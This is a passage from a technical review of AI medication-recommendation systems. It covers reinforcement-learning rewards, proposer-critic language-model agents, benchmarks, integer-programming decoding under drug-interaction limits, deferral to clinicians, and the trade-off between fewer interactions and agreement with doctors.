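In one case, the classifier recommended the antibiotic piperacillin but missed cefepime, which treats many of the same infections. The second model replaced piperacillin with cefepime, which matched the doctor's choice. Across 28 lists containing piperacillin, 89% of the second model's edits were correct.

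Fan and colleagues train the second model by reinforcement learning. It writes eight answers for the same patient, and training makes the better ones more probable. They measure the quality of a list as

quality = Jaccard similarity − α × interaction rate − 0.5 × share of invalid drugs

where invalid drugs are those outside the 151. The weight α sets how much interactions matter. Each added or removed drug gets a reward equal to the change in quality it causes, on top of a reward for the whole answer. LEAP's all-or-nothing reward, by contrast, didn't show which drug was at fault.

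The step rewards add up to the final quality minus the starting quality. Fan and colleagues prove that in theory these rewards favour the same lists as a single reward at the end, so their purpose is to make learning faster and steadier. However, the penalty for an interaction between two drugs isn't divided fairly, because all of it falls on the step that adds the second drug, whichever drug that is.

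The quality formula uses a rate, as EviDrug's penalty does, so it can reward adding harmless drugs. For the toy patient, whose doctor prescribed A, B and C, setting α to 2 gives these values.

| List | Jaccard similarity | Interaction rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| B, C | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

Removing A earns a reward of 1.00, which makes sense if the patient can do without it. But adding D earns 0.42, although the doctor didn't prescribe D and both interactions remain.

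The same thing can happen with lists of realistic length. Suppose a list has 21 drugs, including 14 of the 23 the doctor prescribed, and 28 of its 210 drug pairs interact. Adding a wrong drug that interacts with none of the others lowers the Jaccard similarity by 0.015 and the interaction rate by 0.012. The reward for adding it is positive when α is above about 1.2. Fan and colleagues used α values of 0, 2, 5 and higher, up to 50, so every setting with a penalty would reward this addition.

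### FLAME's accuracy and its trade-off curve

On MIMIC-III, FLAME had a Jaccard similarity of 0.484, compared with 0.470 for LAMO, 0.417 for RAREMed and 0.356 for SafeDrug. These scores are for individual drugs, not level 3 codes. Fan and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of FLAME.

| Version of FLAME | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.4836 |
| Reward for the whole answer only | 0.4813 |
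| Classifier alone | 0.4785 |
| No diagnosis or procedure codes | 0.4535 |
| No vectors from other models | 0.4448 |
| No notes | 0.4104 |

The second model improves accuracy by only 0.005, and about half of that comes from the step rewards. The notes improve accuracy far more. Without them, FLAME is slightly less accurate than RAREMed, so its lead over the older recommenders seems to come from the notes rather than from how it builds the list.

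FLAME also receives vectors, produced by RAREMed and other models, that describe the patient, the codes and the drugs' molecules. Replacing these with random vectors kept about half of their benefit, with a similarity of 0.4653. Some of the gain may therefore come just from having an extra label for each item, as with the molecular encoders in the previous section.

The stronger argument for the second model is control over interactions. The classifier learns to imitate doctors, so its interaction rate is 13.4%, close to their 13.7%. Fan and colleagues varied α and plotted Jaccard similarity against the interaction rate. They report that FLAME consistently balanced the two better than the older recommenders with an adjustable penalty.

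This curve is more informative than a single pair of scores because it lets readers compare accuracy at the same interaction rate. But it doesn't isolate the effect of FLAME's reward, because the older recommenders don't read notes and start from a lower accuracy. LAMO reads notes, but Fan and colleagues left it out because it has no safety setting. The curve also doesn't show how long the lists are, so a lower interaction rate could partly come from adding harmless drugs. Each value of α requires its own training run, whereas the exact decoding method in the next section works directly on FLAME's drug scores.

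Wang and colleagues later retrained both language models to compare them with RES-MR, using 593 drugs on MIMIC-III and interactions from DrugBank. FLAME was again slightly more accurate than LAMO (0.260 against 0.251), but its interaction rate was higher (12.9% against 11.2%), even though LAMO has no interaction data. FLAME may have run with a low α, but an interaction term in the reward evidently doesn't guarantee a lower rate.

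Reinforcement learning had a larger effect in RES-MR itself, where it lowered the interaction rate from 15.1% to 10.3% and raised the Jaccard similarity from 0.267 to 0.280. The reward covers accuracy, interactions and the patient's own risk limit, so the improvement doesn't come from the interaction term alone.

### Other hospitals and later years

Zhao et al. and Fan et al. each tested models trained on MIMIC-III on newer records from the same hospital (MIMIC-IV) and on eICU, a collection from more than 200 US hospitals. Accuracy fell for every model that Zhao et al. tested, but LAMO remained more accurate than the older recommenders, and its lead over RAREMed grew on records from later years. FLAME outperformed LAMO in both of Fan et al.'s tests. On eICU, LAMO's closest rival was untuned GPT-4, even though GPT-4 listed far too many drugs.

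The diagnosis codes are probably the main reason. The Boston hospital gradually switched from the ninth to the tenth version of ICD, and other hospitals code differently. A recommender that has learned a vector for each old code can do little with a new one, but a language model can read the new code's description. The test on later years is slightly easier than it sounds because the datasets overlap in time. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019, so some of the earliest test patients may also be in the training data.

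Retraining the older recommenders on the new data removes much of FLAME's advantage. Wang and colleagues converted all the diagnoses to ICD-9 and trained every comparison model separately on each dataset. FLAME's Jaccard similarity was then only 0.009 higher than MoleRec's on MIMIC-IV and 0.007 higher than RAREMed's on eICU. A language model is therefore most useful to a hospital that can't train a recommender on its own records.

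LAMO could also handle some drugs that were missing from its training data. It did well when it had learned about similar drugs, such as other psychiatric drugs, and less well when the new drug belonged to a different group.

### A proposer and a critic

Newer systems divide the work between several language-model agents without fine-tuning them. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* describes SEMPA, in which one copy of GLM-5 proposes a drug list and another criticises it. The system first retrieves candidate drugs and their DrugBank entries. The critic scores each proposal for safety, drug mechanism, logic and how well it covers the patient's illnesses. The proposer then revises the list, and this repeats for up to five rounds. A rule-based filter then checks for interactions and contraindications. SEMPA rewrites its own instructions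 after comparing earlier lists with what doctors prescribed, but keeps them fixed during testing.

The paper includes a fairly well-controlled comparison, which runs several methods with GLM-5 on the same 100 MIMIC-IV stays.

| Method | Jaccard similarity | Interaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.147 | 6.7% |
| Prompt with retrieved candidate drugs | 0.245 | 4.9% |
| ReAct, one agent that uses tools | 0.094 | 0.05% |
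| Reflexion, one agent that criticises itself | 0.012 | 9.0% |
| SEMPA | 0.318 | 1.6% |

SEMPA is clearly more accurate than a plain prompt to the same language model, and retrieval provides more than half of the gain. On average, the critic makes the drug lists more complete but does not reduce interactions. Without it, the interaction rate fell from 1.7% to zero, but the Jaccard similarity also fell, from 0.312 to 0.187, because the proposer gave short, overcautious lists.

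The interaction filter seems to have almost no effect. It allows a severity-weighted interaction rate of up to 0.5, so a list of 20 drugs could contain 95 severe interactions and still pass. Removing the filter raised the interaction rate only from 1.7% to 1.8%. In a separate test, a limit of 1, which no list can exceed, gave about the same rate as a limit of 0.5.

In one case, the patient had heart failure, diabetes and poor kidney function. The proposer's first list included ketorolac, a painkiller that can damage the kidneys, and metformin, a diabetes drug that can be dangerous when the kidneys work poorly. The critic flagged both, citing DrugBank, and the proposer removed them. When the researchers took away the DrugBank entries, the critic flagged neither drug, which is good evidence that the source mattered.

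The critic's final review raised no further safety concerns about this patient's list. But the list included both lisinopril and spironolactone, a combination that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, especially in someone with poor kidney function. Doctors often prescribe both for heart failure but monitor potassium closely.

SEMPA's Jaccard similarity was below 0.20 on 23 of the 100 stays. In eight of these, the critic warned about kidney or liver damage and the proposer dropped a whole class of drugs when a lower dose would have been enough. Nine involved rare diseases, and in six the agents couldn't settle a conflict between guidelines.

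The evidence that SEMPA beats older recommenders is weaker. Its Jaccard similarity was 0.312, against 0.307 for SafeDrug, a difference within the variation between runs. The main reported gain, 57.7%, is in F1. F1 here counts any drug of the right class as correct, while Jaccard similarity requires the exact name. This F1 is so lenient that Reflexion scored 0.515, above SafeDrug's 0.463, although almost none of its drugs matched by name. GAMENet also gave nearly every patient the same 25 drugs, so its training had probably failed.

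A critic can only use the information it receives. *Coupled Graph--Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026) criticises existing recommenders for not asking for missing information about patients with several illnesses. It adds that current benchmarks don't test whether an agent detects missing information, asks a useful question and changes its decision in response to the answer.

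### Language models as graders

Overlap with the actual prescription doesn't measure whether an explanation is sound, so researchers often ask a language model to judge. GLM-5, which also wrote SEMPA's drug lists, rated SEMPA's overall clinical acceptability at 4.56 out of 5, and GPT-4o rated it at 4.40. No other system scored above 3.20.

GPT-4o also put SEMPA ahead, so its lead can't be due only to GLM-5 favouring its own work. But both graders rated GAMENet at least as high as any other older recommender for acceptability, even though it gave almost everyone the same list. The paper claims that the two graders ranked the systems identically on every measure, but in its own results for safety, GLM-5 put the older model RETAIN second and GPT-4o put it last. A check against the Beers criteria, a published list of drugs that older people should usually avoid, is more convincing. SEMPA recommended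 such drugs 61% less often than RETAIN.

GPT-5 wrote the explanations used to train RES-MR and later helped grade the results. It could see the actual prescription when it wrote the explanations, so it was justifying a known answer and could have justified a doctor's mistake too. Wang and colleagues also asked three people with medical or pharmaceutical training to compare the outputs for 50 patients without knowing which system had produced them. Like GPT-5, these reviewers preferred RES-MR, which makes the result more credible than GPT-5's judgement alone.

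### RxEval's test of 16 models

RxEval uses a fixed answer key instead of a grader. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues tested 16 language models on its 1,547 multiple-choice questions. Each question has two correct options on average, and the model isn't told how many to choose. The table gives percentages for some of the models.

| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
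| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46.1 | 76.5 | 84.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 79.2 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 48.7 | 80.4 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 36.7 | 71.5 | 45.2 |
| Random choice | 1.1 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.3 |

F1 ranged from 45.18 to 77.10. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest F1 and chose exactly the right set in 46.10% of questions. GPT-5 did so more often, in 48.70% of questions, although the abstract gives 46.10% as the best exact match.

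Over-prescribing is no longer universal. Llama-3.1-8B still chose far too many drugs, but GPT-5 left out correct drugs more often than it added wrong ones. However, the question format limits over-prescribing, because the average question has only five wrong options, compared with more than 100 in LAMO's test.

Progress in general models raised F1 scores much more than extra medical training did. Three models with extra medical training scored only 1.2 to 2.2 points higher than comparable general models, while GPT-5 scored 12.9 points higher than GPT-4o. The scores don't cover models released since May 2026. Those models may well do better, though GPT-5.4 scored only 0.1 points higher than GPT-5.

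An exact match is a strict standard, especially for long prescriptions. GPT-5 got 69.2% of questions exactly right when one drug was correct, but only 6.0% when at least seven were. Chen and colleagues compare the models with each other and with random choice, not with doctors, so we don't know how often a second doctor would choose exactly the same drugs. Models from the GPT-5 series also wrote the wrong options and helped decide which questions to keep. This could favour related models, though Gemini-3.1-Pro still had the highest F1.

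The individual mistakes are more worrying than the average scores. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. Gemini-3.1-Pro chose concentrated glucose for a patient whose blood sugar was already high. Both prompts contained the necessary information. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected 85.4% of the allergy errors, so most of these errors came from failing to apply a rule the models had already learned.

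Other mistakes came from faulty inferences. GPT-5.4 recommended intravenous magnesium for a patient whose blood test pointed to poor kidney function, even though the kidneys clear magnesium from the body. Gemini-3.1-Pro recommended labetalol for high blood pressure caused by alcohol withdrawal.

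## Enforcing an interaction limit when the final list is chosen

Penalties and rewards during training make interacting pairs less likely, but the model still recommends any pair whose two scores are high enough. A limit is a condition that every list must satisfy before the system outputs it, such as no interacting pairs or at most 28. Because the condition applies to the finished list, researchers enforce it during decoding, the step that turns drug scores into a list. This requires no retraining, so a hospital could set a different limit for each patient. The limit counts only interactions recorded in the interaction graph, so it does not block dangerous pairs that are missing from the graph.

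### Repairing a list one drug at a time

The simplest way to meet a limit is to repair the model's list of highest-scoring drugs. In the version Agarwal and colleagues tested, as long as the list has too many linked pairs, the program picks one pair and removes the drug with the lower score. It then refills the list to its original length, each time adding the highest-scoring drug that keeps the list within the limit.

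Suppose the toy patient must get three drugs with no interactions. The starting list is A, B and C. A interacts with both B and C, so repair removes B, which scores lower than A, and then C. Only D and E can be added to A without an interaction, so the final list is A, D and E. Its total score is 1.65, and its Jaccard similarity to the doctor's prescription (A, B and C) is 0.2.

At the first step, the program compared A only with B and kept A, which also ruled out C. A better rule is to remove the drug with the most links first. Here that drug is A, and the refilled list is B, C and D, with a total score of 1.90 and a similarity of 0.5.

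This rule can fail too. If B scored 0.55 and C 0.50, removing A would leave B, C and D, which total 1.45, while A, D and E would total 1.65. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a step that swaps a drug on the list for one outside it whenever this raises the total score without exceeding the interaction limit. It wouldn't help here, because adding A requires removing both B and C, and the program swaps only one drug at a time.

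### Exact selection

Exact selection finds the list with the highest total score among those that meet the limit. This is easy to do by hand for the toy patient, who has ten possible three-drug lists, five of them without interactions.

| List | Total score | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 1.90 | 0.5 |
| B, C, E | 1.85 | 0.5 |
| A, D, E | 1.65 | 0.2 |
| B, D, E | 1.55 | 0.2 |
| C, D, E | 1.45 | 0.2 |

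The best list is B, C and D, which removing the most connected drug also found. But there are about 5 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 27 drugs from 151, so no program can check every list of realistic length. Agarwal and colleagues instead write the task as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each drug i has a variable x(i), which is 1 if the drug is on the list and 0 if it isn't. Each linked pair has a variable y(i, j). The program is to maximise

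sum over all drugs of score(i) × x(i)

subject to these constraints:

- The sum of x(i) over all drugs equals the required number of drugs.
- The sum of y(i, j) over all linked pairs is at most the interaction limit.
- For each linked pair, y(i, j) ≥ x(i) + x(j) − 1.
- For each linked pair, y(i, j) ≤ x(i) and y(i, j) ≤ x(j).
- Each x(i) is 0 or 1, and each y(i, j) lies between 0 and 1.

The third and fourth constraints let us use y to count interactions. The third forces y to be 1 if both drugs are on the list, and the fourth forces it to be 0 if either is missing. Multiplying x(i) by x(j) would give the same count, but the solver requires linear constraints, which contain no products of variables.

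The solver first allows fractional values of x, which makes the problem much easier and gives an upper bound on the total score. It then splits the problem in two, for example into lists with and without a certain drug, and calculates a new bound for each part. If the bound for one part is below the score of a list already found, the solver can discard that part. When no parts remain to check, the best list found is provably optimal.

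### Drugs that have to stay on the list

"Optimal" here refers only to the total score. Like the interaction penalty, exact selection would leave out A even if A were the antibiotic for the toy patient's blood poisoning, because B and C together score more. The score reflects how likely a doctor is to prescribe a drug, and is a poor guide to how much harm leaving it out would do. The list without the antibiotic also scores higher on Jaccard similarity.

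One remedy is to add the constraint x(A) = 1, which forces the list to include A. The best list is then A, D and E, the same list that simple repair happened to produce. D and E are included only to reach the required length. If the program could return a shorter list, A alone might be better, although B and C may also have been treating something.

*PACE-RAG* (2026) describes a recommender, based on a language model, that locks every drug the patient is already taking. The prompt instructs the model never to drop one of these drugs and to add only drugs from a retrieved list of common additions. This protects long-term treatment from accidental omissions, but it also preserves earlier mistakes and drugs that a new illness has made dangerous. Because the rule is only an instruction in a prompt, the model could still break it, whereas any valid solution to an integer program must satisfy its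 constraints.

Locking a treatment often makes more sense than locking a single drug. For example, the heart failure patient in *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* also had an irregular heartbeat and needed an anticoagulant. The doctors used warfarin, while SEMPA chose apixaban because it carries a lower bleeding risk in kidney disease. An integer program could allow either drug by requiring the x values of all suitable anticoagulants to add up to at least 1. Another patient in the paper had HIV, which doctors treat with several drugs at once. SEMPA recommended abacavir, lamivudine and dolutegravir, and dropping one to remove an interaction could let the virus become resistant. Setting their x values equal would make the program choose all three or none. Agarwal and colleagues did not test such constraints.

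Which drugs stay on the list also depends on where the scores come from. SEMPA's repair step removes the drug with the lower retrieval score, which measures how closely a drug is connected to the patient's diagnoses and how much its molecule resembles standard treatments. For the heart failure patient, ketorolac, the painkiller SEMPA's critic had flagged, scored 0.70 and paracetamol scored 0.69, so the repair step would keep ketorolac if it had to remove one of them.

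### The experiment on FLAME's scores

In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues compared exact selection with three repair methods on MIMIC-III. They used drug scores from FLAME's classifier, which they did not retrain, and FLAME's graph of 151 drugs and 1,425 links. The classifier received no clinical notes, which partly explains why its accuracy is well below FLAME's published result.

For each patient, all four methods had to return the same number of drugs, 26.8 on average. This makes the comparison fair, since no method could meet the limit by shortening its list or lower its interaction rate by adding harmless drugs.

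The three limits allowed interactions in at most 13.6%, 10% and 8% of the drug pairs in a list. A list of 27 drugs has 351 pairs, so even the 8% limit allows 28 interacting pairs. The table gives the Jaccard similarity for the test patients.

| Method | Limit 13.6% | Limit 10% | Limit 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple repair | 0.4107 | 0.3920 | 0.3790 |
| Most connected drug first | 0.4155 | 0.4035 | 0.3937 |
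| The same, then single exchanges | 0.4186 | 0.4062 | 0.3963 |
| Exact selection | 0.4207 | 0.4112 | 0.4027 |

Exact selection was the most accurate method at every limit. Its lead over the best repair method was 0.0021 at the loose limit (95% confidence interval 0.0010 to 0.0031), 0.0050 at the middle one (0.0036 to 0.0063) and 0.0064 at the strict one (0.0049 to 0.0078). Results were almost the same in a separate group of validation patients. The lead also remained when Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods at equal achieved interaction rates, and when they replaced the scores with probabilities or ranks. The last check matters because exact selection adds up the scores, so its choice can depend on the gaps between them as well as their order.

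At the strict limit, exact selection got slightly more drugs right than the best repair method, averaging 14.66 correct drugs per list compared with 14.48, or about one more for every six lists. Simple repair averaged 13.99, so most of the improvement over simple repair came from using a better repair rule. A hospital without an integer-programming solver would lose little accuracy by removing the drugs with the most interactions first.

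As Agarwal and colleagues also report, exact selection removed more wrong drugs than the repair methods did. But each method had to replace every drug it removed, and most of the replacements were also wrong. All four methods ended up with fewer correct drugs than the original lists, which averaged 15.22, and with more wrong ones. Shorter lists might have avoided some of this. For the toy patient, B and C alone have a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 to the doctor's prescription, and adding D lowers it to 0.5.

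Agarwal and colleagues use "safety" to mean only meeting the benchmark's interaction limit. They state that meeting the limit doesn't establish clinical safety or usefulness, and that the limit ignores severity, dose, timing, allergies and organ function. They chose the three limits to study the methods, not as acceptable levels of risk.

### HEM-Med's weighted objective

A decoder can also weigh interactions against the drug scores instead of limiting them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HEM-Med*, describe a recommender that learns from many hospitals and chooses the list with the highest value of

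sum of ln(probability) over the chosen drugs + ln(probability of a list of this length) − λ₁ × sum over pairs of severity × (1 − confidence) − λ₂ × number of duplicates

The first term favours drugs that suit the patient. On its own, it would favour an empty list, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. The second term prevents this by favouring lists of a likely length. "Confidence" reflects how strongly past prescribing supports giving the two drugs together. Duplicates are drugs from the same therapeutic category. The two λ weights set how much interactions and duplicates count.

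For the toy patient, suppose that both interactions have a severity of 1, λ₁ is 1, and the list must have three drugs, none of them duplicates. Without the interaction term, the list A, B and C has a value of −0.69, and the list B, C and D has a value of −1.50. If doctors rarely combine A with B or C and the confidence is 0.2 for both pairs, the interaction term is 1.6. The value of A, B and C falls to −2.29, so the program chooses B, C and D. If the confidence is 0.8 for both pairs, the term is only 0.4, and the program recommends A, B and C, which includes both severe interactions.

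This method penalizes interactions during decoding but does not guarantee that the final list stays within a set limit. Unlike a plain count of interacting pairs, the penalty accounts for severity. Its discount for pairs that doctors often prescribe together is harder to judge. *Drug Package Recommendation via Interaction-aware Graph Induction* (2021) describes an earlier, similar rule, which deletes one drug of an antagonistic pair only if doctors seldom prescribe the two together. Like the adjusted interaction rate, the discount relies on past prescribing, so it can lower the penalty for a common but dangerous pair, such as aspirin with warfarin.

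On records from 149 hospitals in the eICU database, HEM-Med had an interaction rate of 0.0831, compared with about 0.117 for the doctors' prescriptions. Without interaction-aware decoding, its interaction rate rose to 0.1254 and its Jaccard similarity fell from 0.325 to 0.284. The drop in similarity is surprising if this decoding step only discourages interactions. The test probably also removed the terms for length and duplicates, so it doesn't show the effect of the interaction term alone. The average list length isn't reported, so the number of interactions per patient is unknown.

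### Limits that no useful list can meet

If the toy patient needs both A and B, no acceptable list is free of interactions. An integer program with both drugs locked would report that it has no solution. This is helpful because the doctor can then see that the patient's needs conflict with the limit. Without the locks, the program would return B, C and D, with no warning that the list omits a drug the patient needs.

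Long lists cause a similar problem. Drugs in FLAME's graph have about 19 links each on average. Turán's theorem guarantees only that a graph with that many drugs and links contains at least eight drugs with no links among them, and the patient may have no use for those eight. A program that must return 27 drugs will fill the list with poorly matched ones as the limit tightens, so a steep drop in the total score is a warning sign.

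When the limit and the patient's needs conflict, a program that chooses only drug names can't manage the interaction through monitoring, dose changes or timing, as a doctor might. The SEMPA paper proposes adding dose changes to the system's options. It also acknowledges that SEMPA uses the same limit for everyone, although the limit should depend on age, kidney and liver function, frailty and the goals of care.

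Another approach is to limit omissions. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, measure how far each prescribed drug is from the closest recommended one in the ATC system. An exact match counts as 0 and a drug from a different main group as 1. If the doctor prescribed metoprolol and the list has carvedilol instead, the distance is 0.25, because the two share the first three of the four levels used. The method averages these distances for each patient, then chooses the shortest lists for which

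(sum of the averages for n past patients + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ tolerance

The 1 allows for the worst possible result in the next patient. This guarantees that the expected distance for a new patient is within the tolerance, provided that new patients resemble past ones. The guarantee covers only the average. For example, nine patients with a distance of 0.1 and one with 0.9 average 0.18, which meets a tolerance of 0.2 even though the tenth patient gets almost nothing suitable.

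Protecting against omissions also makes lists longer. On MIMIC-IV, tightening the tolerance from 0.35 to 0.125 raised the average length from 11.7 codes to 28.5, and the share of prescribed drugs found from 55% to 81%. When Gu and colleagues applied the same tolerance of 0.125 to the worst-matched quarter of each patient's drugs, the lists grew to 62.9 codes. Longer lists contain many more pairs of drugs that could interact, with 66 pairs in a list of 12 codes and 1,953 in a list of 63. Often, therefore, no list would meet strict limits on both omissions and interactions.

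### When to defer to a clinician

A system can defer, leaving the decision to a clinician, when no list meets both the limit and the patient's needs, or when it is unsure of its answer. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral when unsure on the records of children with epilepsy at two Ugandan referral centres. A language model learned local prescribing habits by revising its own instructions over 15 rounds. The researchers then ran up to five of the resulting versions on each case and measured confidence by how much they agreed, giving more weight to the versions that had done best on validation patients.

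| Cases the system keeps | Agreement with doctors, first centre | Agreement with doctors, second centre |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

At the second centre, these figures imply agreement of only about 55% in the less confident half, so the confidence measure separates easy cases from hard ones well. The hard cases probably include many where interactions matter most. At the first visit there, one of the model's three suggestions matched the doctor's choice for 87% of children on a single drug, but for only 40% of those on a combination. The model also chose from only ten drugs. On a hospital list of 27 drugs, an exact match would be very rare, and a system would need a separate measure of confidence for each drug or decision.

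Rajesh and colleagues set their confidence thresholds after the fact to show the trade-off. They write that a clinic would have to fix its threshold in advance on separate data, watch for changes in its patients, and have a clinician oversee every recommendation, including those with high confidence. Confidence is the system's estimate of how likely the doctor is to agree, so it can also be high for a common mistake.

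A rule in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) depends instead on the treatment's estimated effect on the patient. The system defers if the uncertainty interval for that effect includes zero, meaning the treatment might help or harm. For example, it can recommend a drug estimated to lower the risk of death by 1 to 5 percentage points, but it defers if the interval runs from a 1-point increase to a 5-point reduction. The estimated effect is much closer to what a doctor needs to know when choosing which of two interacting drugs to drop. But it is difficult to estimate from hospital records, because sicker patients get different drugs. The interval has to allow for unrecorded differences between patients, and the user has to decide how large those might be.

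## Why fewer interactions usually cost agreement with prescribers

A stricter limit on interactions usually lowers the Jaccard similarity between a recommender's medication lists and doctors' lists, whether the limit acts during training or during decoding. Some loss is unavoidable because doctors' lists contain interacting pairs, and a model that avoids those pairs can't fully match the lists. Whether the loss matters to patients depends on how often the doctors were right, which the benchmarks don't record.

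### SafeDrug at different targets

Yang and colleagues trained SafeDrug separately for nine target interaction rates from 0 to 0.08 and ran the experiment five times. The table gives average results for five of the targets. The last column is the usual rough estimate.

| Target | Interaction rate | Average number of drug codes | Jaccard similarity | Estimated linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.0722 | 20.8 | 0.5250 | 14.8 |
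| 0.06 | 0.0589 | 19.9 | 0.5213 | 11.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.0381 | 18.9 | 0.5083 | 6.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.0254 | 17.6 | 0.4741 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 0.0073 | 13.8 | 0.4198 | 0.6 |

Lowering the target interaction rate from 0.08 to 0.06 cuts the actual rate by 18% and the Jaccard similarity by less than 1%. The 0.0037 drop in similarity is barely larger than the standard deviation of 0.0030 reported for SafeDrug in the main experiment, but it is probably real because similarity fell at each of the eight steps from 0.08 to 0.

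The loss for each avoided interaction then rises quickly as the target falls. Between the targets of 0.08 and 0.06, SafeDrug loses about 0.001 of similarity for each linked pair it avoids. Between 0.02 and 0, it loses about 0.018, roughly 18 times as much. Yang and colleagues say that accuracy drops dramatically below a target of 0.02, but the decline steepens before that. The loss is already ten times as large between 0.03 and 0.02 as between 0.08 and 0.07.

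An example helps explain the flat part. Suppose a doctor prescribes 20 drugs and a model recommends 21, of which 14 match. The Jaccard similarity is 14/27, or 0.52. If the model drops one matching drug and two others, the similarity is 13/25, which is also 0.52. A model can therefore remove quite a few drugs without reducing agreement, as long as the doctor didn't order most of them. It can meet a loose interaction target largely by dropping drugs with borderline scores, but a strict target also requires dropping drugs with high scores, most of which the doctor ordered.

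SafeDrug's published averages fit this account. The estimates here assume that doctors prescribed 19.9 drug codes per stay, the more plausible of the two published figures. Lowering the target interaction rate from 0.08 to 0.06 removes about 0.35 correct codes and 0.5 incorrect ones per stay, while lowering it from 0.02 to 0 removes about 2.1 correct codes and 1.7 incorrect ones. Over the whole range, the share of prescribed drugs that SafeDrug recommends falls from about 70% to 50%.

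### Where the lost agreement comes from

Part of the loss arises because models are scored against doctors' prescriptions, which themselves contain interacting drugs. Even a model that could predict a doctor's list exactly would lose points for avoiding every interaction in it. For example, a list of 20 drugs might contain 15 interacting pairs, which is close to the average rate. If one drug is involved in all 15 pairs, the model can leave it out, match the other 19 and reach a similarity of 0.95. In the worst arrangement, where the interactions fall within many small groups of drugs, the model can keep at most nine of the 20, and the similarity can't exceed 0.45.

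This loss of agreement does not show whether the model's list is worse for the patient, because the similarity is the same whether the missing drug was vital or unnecessary.

Shorter lists also reduce agreement. At a target interaction rate of zero, SafeDrug recommends 13.8 codes on average. If the doctor ordered 19.9 codes, even an error-free list of 13.8 would have a similarity of only 0.69. But length can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell in Agarwal and colleagues' decoding experiment, where every list kept its original length.

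SafeDrug's ranking of the drugs gets worse too. Its PRAUC, which doesn't depend on where the list is cut off, falls from 0.769 at a target of 0.08 to 0.690 at a target of zero. The penalty must be pushing some prescribed drugs below drugs that the doctor didn't order, because only shortening the lists, for example by lowering every score equally, would leave the PRAUC unchanged. One would expect this from a penalty that most strongly affects drugs with many recorded interactions. It is the most worrying part of the loss of agreement, since it can replace a useful drug with a less useful one that has fewer recorded interactions.

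### Patients whose doctors prescribed many interactions

Yang and colleagues tested SafeDrug on hospital stays with high actual interaction rates, gradually raising the minimum rate for inclusion to 0.20. They suspect that accuracy fell because the model recommends fewer drugs for these patients.

That is plausible, and it would mean that the penalty reduces accuracy most for patients with the most difficult combinations. But the length of the drug lists could also be the reason. A short list can reach a high rate with only one or two interactions, while a list of 20 drugs needs 38 interacting pairs to reach 0.20, so a high cut-off probably leaves mostly short lists. In a second test, Yang and colleagues found that SafeDrug is less accurate when the doctor prescribed few drugs, which they attribute to less data and more noise. The model may also recommend fewer drugs to the high-rate patients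 because their doctors prescribed fewer.

Comparing patients with equally long prescriptions would help separate these explanations. So would repeating the test on a version of SafeDrug without the penalty, where the drop should be smaller if the penalty is causing it.

### The argument for interacting less than doctors do

Yang and colleagues think a recommender should have a lower interaction rate than doctors do, which would justify some lost agreement. But a lower rate means better prescriptions only if the drug pairs in the graph were harmful for the patients who received them, prescribing them was a mistake rather than a considered choice, and either a suitable substitute exists or the patient is safer without the drug. Each of these conditions holds in some cases but not in general.

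As the Australian study found, most flagged pairs do no detectable harm. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) examined why, using 1,799 alerts that prescribing software produced for 160 patients at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. More than half of the alerts were about interactions. Two pharmacists independently reviewed all 609 severe alerts and 38 others about duplicate drugs. They judged the content correct in 82.7% of the alerts they reviewed, but considered only 19.6% of the correct alerts relevant to the patient.

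The share for interaction alerts alone is probably lower, because alerts about duplicates and kidney function were most often relevant. For example, the blood pressure drug candesartan and the diuretic spironolactone can both raise potassium, so an alert about combining them is correct, but the pharmacists counted it as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. This may be a little generous to the doctors, because the pharmacists checked each patient once, within three days of admission, and potassium can rise later.

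### Combinations given on purpose

Doctors often prescribe two drugs that interact because they want the effects of both. For many heart failure patients whose hearts pump weakly, guidelines recommend combining an ACE inhibitor or similar drug with spironolactone or a related drug. Because this combination can raise potassium too high, the guidelines call for regular blood tests. For patients with a new coronary stent, guidelines recommend aspirin and a second anti-clotting drug, usually for a limited time, because the risk of a blocked stent outweighs the added risk of bleeding.

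A level 3 benchmark treats these two drug combinations differently for no medical reason. ACE inhibitors (C09A) and spironolactone (C03D) have separate codes, so the benchmark can penalise a model for recommending them together if the graph links the codes. Aspirin used to prevent clots and clopidogrel, the drug usually added to it, share the code B01A, so the benchmark can't penalise that combination.

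Deliberate combinations are especially common in intensive care, where the MIMIC records come from. *Clinical significance of potential drug–drug interactions in a pediatric intensive care unit* gives the example of opioids with benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. Together they can stop a patient breathing, but intensive-care doctors use them for pain relief and sedation, often in patients on a ventilator. *Drug Utilization and Potential Drug-Drug Interactions within an Intensive Care Unit*, from an Egyptian university hospital, says that staff can manage the vast majority of potential interactions there by monitoring patients. For instance, if a combination disturbs the heart rhythm, staff can see it on the monitor and stop the drug.

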